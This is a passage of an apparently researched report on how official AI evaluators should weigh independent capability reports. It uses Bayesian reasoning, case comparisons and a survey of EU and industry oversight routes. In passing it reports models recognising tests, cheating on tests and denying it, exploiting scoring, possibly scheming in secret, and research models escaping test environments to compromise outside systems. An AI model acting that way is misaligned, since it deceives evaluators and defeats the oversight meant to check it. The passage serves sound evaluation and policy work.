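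### The errors each tester makes and catches

Developers are best placed to notice that a test failed because of wrong settings, and they can also check whether an answer was in the training data. But they can easily miss that their own assumptions are wrong, or that they have interpreted mixed evidence in a way that favors a release.

The institutes can compare models from competing companies on the same private tasks, so they can catch a developer that exaggerates its lead or misses a dangerous ability. Their standard set-ups may underestimate an unusual model, and their tests can miss problems that appear only in real work. Very few people can check CAISI's classified or unpublished assessments, so an ordinary scoring mistake could go unnoticed for a long time.

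A contracted evaluator with good access can catch a gap between what a company tells the public and what it knows, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring. An evaluator that sees only documents the company chose will probably miss whatever the company left out or never noticed.

Practitioners are the most likely to find that a respectable score predicts little about how a model performs on a real program, or that a simple change of scaffold can greatly improve its performance. Their typical mistakes are treating the public version's failure as the model's limit, giving the model part of the answer, and generalising from one run or one program.

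All of these testers could make the same mistake if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk assessment and concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Agreement among testers is weaker evidence if the model recognised all of their tests, even if the testers had different access and interests.

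## When an independent report should change an official judgement

Official bodies can't investigate every outside report that seems to contradict them, and many of these reports don't conflict with the official conclusion. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives policymakers three questions: what exactly someone is claiming, what they actually tested, and whether the two match. The paper applies these to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but not the claim that it can reason like a graduate in general.

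The same questions apply to an outside report. If it bears on the official claim, how much the official judgement should change depends on the quality of the report's evidence.

### What made some reports informative

Six of the outside reports differ greatly in how much they gave an official body to work with:

| Report | Result others could check | Unseen tasks | Matched comparison | Settings | Attempts | Claim it addressed |
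|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero's Naptime | Automatic grading | Artificial programs | Same models in Meta's set-up | Described | Up to 20 | Meta's low scores |
| Fort's first FreeBSD test | Transcripts, no working attack | No | Mythos Preview not run | Described | One per model, later three | Anthropic's, in part |
| Mozilla's Firefox search | Test cases that trigger the bug | Unknown flaws | None | Partly described | Not stated | Anthropic's, on finding flaws |
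| Lebovic's GLM-5.1 test | Working exploits, for secret flaws | Yes | Opus 4.6 | Token budgets | One run | White House memorandum |
| Forum comment on Kimi K3 | None | – | Impressions of other models | None | None given | Joint AISI and CAISI assessment |
| Active Site's trial | Blind laboratory measurements | Harmless tasks | Randomised internet-only group | Described | 153 people | Developers' precautions |

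Naptime is the only one of the six that directly overturned the result it disputed. It got higher scores from the same models on the same tasks, so Meta's scores could not have been the models' limit. The forum comment addressed an official judgement just as directly, but its only checkable content was an argument about how AISI counts tokens. That argument was partly right, so such comments are worth reading even when the commenter's experience is weak evidence.

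A model's own account of how it succeeded cannot replace a check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models AISI tested would not admit to cheating when asked. Human review can change a result a great deal. METR's estimate of the length of tasks OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete fell from about 13 hours to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting successes in which the model had exploited the scoring, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

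The right test settings depend on the claim. OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible set-up to show what a model can do, and the same tasks, scoring and budget to show that one model is better than another. Semgrep compared GLM-5.2 with Claude using different scaffolds, so its result is hard to interpret. Settings matter most on long tasks. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 did better in a scaffold that condensed the earlier part of the conversation, so a tester who left that feature out would underestimate the model. A report should also describe any human help the model received.

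The number of attempts affects how surprising a success is and how much it would cost an attacker. If an attack works once in ten tries and each try costs $50, a success costs $500 on average. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult challenges, the cost per success first falls as the budget for each attempt grows, then rises because the extra money goes to attempts that can no longer succeed. A report that gives results for only one budget could therefore make an attack look more expensive than it is.

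### How far a report should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a report should change an estimate. It works with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the report if the model has the capability}}{\text{chance of the report if it doesn't}}$$

Suppose an institute thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some capability, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. It chooses a specialist in advance to test the model, and the specialist documents a success. If such a specialist would report success 18% of the time when the model has the capability and 3% of the time when it doesn't, the report is six times as likely if the capability is real. The odds therefore rise to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%.

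Now suppose that 100 people with the same error rate test the model independently, and the institute hears only that at least one of them succeeded. If the model lacks the capability, the chance of at least one false report is

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%$$

At least one report of success is almost certain if the model has the capability, but that is only about 1.05 times as likely as it would be if the model lacked it. The news therefore raises the institute's estimate from 20% to about 21%. The successful tester's report might match the specialist's word for word, but the institute learns less from it because it would probably have heard such a report even if the model lacked the capability.

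Checking the report changes this. If the institute can catch 99% of false reports without rejecting any true ones, the chance that a false report survives among the 100 falls to about 3%, and a confirmed success raises the estimate to 89%. Knowing everyone's results also helps:

| What the institute learns | How many times likelier if the capability is real | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One tester, chosen in advance, reports success | 6 | 60% |
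| At least one of 100 testers reports success | 1.05 | 21% |
| At least one does, and the institute's check confirms it | 34 | 89% |
| Exactly eight of 100 report success | 0.33 | 8% |
| Exactly nine of 100 report success | 2.3 | 37% |

Eight unchecked reports of success from 100 testers lower the estimated chance that the model has the capability. If it had the capability, about 18 testers should have reported success, and if it didn't, about three should have. Eight reports on social media might therefore count against the capability if 92 other people tried and failed. These figures assume that the testers make their mistakes independently. If they all copied the same faulty task, nine false successes would be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

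Real evidence rarely comes with numerical likelihoods. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They asked whether each piece of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They chose not to publish numerical likelihoods because these would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing.

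Instead, they used five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate support for the claim that, on DeepMind's tasks, the model did not robustly show the stealth of the most skilled humans, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. Words like "moderate" are vaguer than a ratio of six, but they don't suggest a precision that the evidence lacks. The arithmetic can still expose mistakes that words can hide, such as ignoring the testers who found nothing.

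### Overturning "cannot" and overturning "can"

A single success that the institute has confirmed can overturn a judgement that a model lacks a capability. A failed attempt is usually much weaker evidence against a judgement that the model has it. Suppose an institute is 90% sure that a model has a capability, and one of the testers from the example tries to demonstrate it and fails. That tester would fail 82% of the time if the model had the capability and 97% of the time if it didn't, so the failure lowers the estimate only from 90% to 88%.

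When a tester fails to find a capability, the failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks it if the tester is skilled. If an official body is 90% confident that a model has a capability, and a tester would find it 80% of the time if it were there, the tester's failure should lower that confidence to about 65%. Official bodies should therefore give more weight to a skilled team's failure after a serious effort than to a casual user's failure after an afternoon with a chatbot.

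If the institute has already confirmed that a model succeeded at a task, other testers' failures can only show that the model is unreliable or hard to use, which might matter a great deal for a different claim. To overturn the judgement that the model can do the task, a critic has to show that the original success was not genuine, for example because the model had seen the answer, exploited the scoring or received undisclosed help.

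Failures are more directly relevant when the official claim is about a rate or an average benefit. Active Site's laboratory trial could rule out the 15-point gain that forecasters expected, though it could not show that models never help a novice. A poor result from an old model is weak evidence about new ones, but *Frontier Lag* warns that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", since a newer model might fail in the same way.

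### Retest, widen the uncertainty or change the conclusion

An official body can accept or dismiss an outside report, but it can also retest the model, state a wider range of uncertainty, or change its conclusion.

A retest makes sense when an independent report raises a specific doubt about the official set-up and an experiment could settle it. The objection to Kimi K3's token limit and Lebovic's complaint that AISI's tests don't bring out GLM-5.2's full ability both justified a retest, but not a new conclusion.

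*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends deciding how much to retest a changed AI system based on the stakes, the scope of the claim and how hard the change is to inspect. Testers can often keep the parts that haven't changed, such as the task definitions and scoring. The same reasoning applies to outside objections. AISI could have retested Kimi K3 with the same range and scoring, changing only the token budget. The case for a retest was strong because the stakes were high, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

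If a credible doubt will take a long time to resolve, the official body should widen its stated uncertainty in the meantime. Anyone who relies on Active Site's 2025 result should widen their uncertainty now, because the later analysis of the transcripts makes the result weaker evidence about newer models. UK AISI / CAISI could have shown the uncertainty about Kimi K3 by publishing the model's average number of steps at several budgets.

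Reports should show wider uncertainty even if a policy needs a yes-or-no answer, so *When benchmark inferences do not compose* recommends that they keep the continuous estimates. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it published Claude Opus 4's uplift ratio alongside its threshold.

Changing the conclusion requires stronger evidence. For example, the official body might confirm that the model succeeded at something it had said the model couldn't do, or discover that a success it had reported was invalid. None of the outside reports provided such evidence for changing AISI's April judgement of Mythos Preview or the joint judgement of Kimi K3.

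Sometimes an independent report shows only that the official test was too narrow to support the official claim. The claim should then be narrowed, not reversed, because a flawed argument that a model lacks a capability doesn't prove that the model has it. Barrett and colleagues' review, for example, gave good reasons to think that DeepMind's tests supported a narrower conclusion than DeepMind had drawn, but it did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

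### Objections to waiting for evidence

Good documentation takes time, and an official body that waits for it could be too late to prevent severe harm. This is a serious objection to waiting before taking precautions, but a much weaker one to waiting before changing a conclusion. If a precaution would reliably prevent the harm, it is worth taking when

$$\text{probability of the capability} \times \text{harm prevented} > \text{cost of the precaution}$$

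If a harm would be ten times as great as the burden of a precaution, the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of harm is above 10%. An institute that puts the probability at 20% should recommend the precaution without waiting for an outside report, and an anecdote that raises the estimate to 21% doesn't change that recommendation. Severe harm is a reason to act at a lower probability, but it doesn't make a weak report stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2025, when they added biological safeguards without concluding that their models had crossed the relevant capability threshold.

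Precautions can also do unnecessary harm. The Commerce Department's June order made Anthropic disable two models for everyone over what was later described as a narrow jailbreak. When a claim is urgent, the best response is usually a quick private check. If a tester says that a model wrote a working attack, an institute can ask for the attack and run it on an isolated machine, which should take far less time than designing a new evaluation. This works less well for claims about uplift, because watching one person succeed can't confirm an average benefit.

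Responding to anecdotes could also reward hype. If an institute revised its judgement whenever a surprising claim spread widely, security companies would have even more reason to publish their luckiest results. But ignoring every informal report would also be a mistake, since a forum comment can contain a correct technical point. An institute can respond to a promising anecdote by requesting evidence or running a small retest. If it changes its conclusions only for results it has confirmed, a company gains little from a claim that fails the check.

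Even this takes staff time. curl's maintainers had to assess 45 claimed vulnerabilities to confirm five minor ones, and Barrett and colleagues needed about four months of one person's work to review a single safety argument. An institute therefore has to be selective, and could sensibly start with reports that concern the claim it made, involve a serious danger and include something it can run.

Critics can also reply, correctly, that official testers select their tasks too. The institutes placed Kimi K3 on a general cyber scale using flaws from one program, and AISI has only a few ranges. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is never a direct measurement of capability, and that treating it as evidence assumes a theory of what capability is. They show that different modelling assumptions can lead to very different reported performance. Institutes make such assumptions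 just as practitioners do, so their results deserve the same questions.

Official tests have one advantage, which is that an institute running the same tasks on every model can't easily choose tasks that suit a particular one, whereas a practitioner can try several and publish the most striking result. Institutes can also make their tasks less artificial. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the design of Zero Energy, the range without planted weaknesses, also went through a security review. But a review doesn't show that the network is typical of real ones, and practitioners with access to other systems could help to find out whether it is.

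### Formal routes for outside evidence

The European Union has the most detailed formal route. Its AI Act imposes obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them a way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the code must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, which makes it harder for the developer to dismiss unfavourable evidence later.

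The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its explanation has been "materially undermined". The code's examples include developments that cast serious doubt on whether the tests apply to the real world, major improvements in testing methods, and other signs that the assessment is materially inaccurate. A result like Naptime's, in which a better set-up turned very low scores into high ones, would be a strong case for an update. The code also requires developers to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model. If a practitioner with ordinary tools finds a dangerous ability that the developer missed, the developer's testing may not have met that standard.

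Independent evaluators should also get better access under the code. Developers must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to a model's most capable public version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Practitioners who now have only the public product would benefit if a developer selected them. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days after learning of it.

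The code is weaker on what happens next, because the developer itself decides whether its grounds for an update are reasonable and only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". When identifying risks, it must take account of relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel, but it has no similar duty to consider a practitioner's blog post. The code lists anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and the monitoring of public forums only as examples of how developers might gather evidence after release. A practitioner with a strong result might therefore do better to take it to the AI Office.

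Outside Europe, developers mostly set their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, so an outsider can't predict what evidence would change a company's decision. Low scores are partly to be expected in a young industry, and the scores measure written commitments, so a company might behave better than its policy requires.

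Published standards help more with reporting outside evidence than with weighing it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to briefly describe other important evidence, including evaluations by external parties. It acknowledges little consensus on how to interpret test results or use them in decisions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm developers' claims and supplement their expertise. Such confirmation is useful only if the assessor could also have reached and published the opposite conclusion.

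Several companies promised in September 2026 to go further and embed evaluators with access like an employee's. This could help outsiders check incidents like those Holz describes in *Who checks what AI can do?*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that research models had escaped their intended test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, which nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

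Evaluators have published their own conditions for such arrangements. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to use several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Those disagreements would show readers the real uncertainty much better than a single agreed verdict. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims, and warns that the exercise may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

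Embedded evaluation still leaves out the maintainer or virologist who has no agreement but finds something important. Neither AISI nor its American counterpart seems to have published a procedure for reconsidering a capability judgement when such a person objects. The Belfer Center compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies act on findings more consistently. The institutes could adopt a modest version without new legislation. They could reply briefly in public to each serious outside challenge, stating whether they will retest, widen their uncertainty or change their conclusion, and why.
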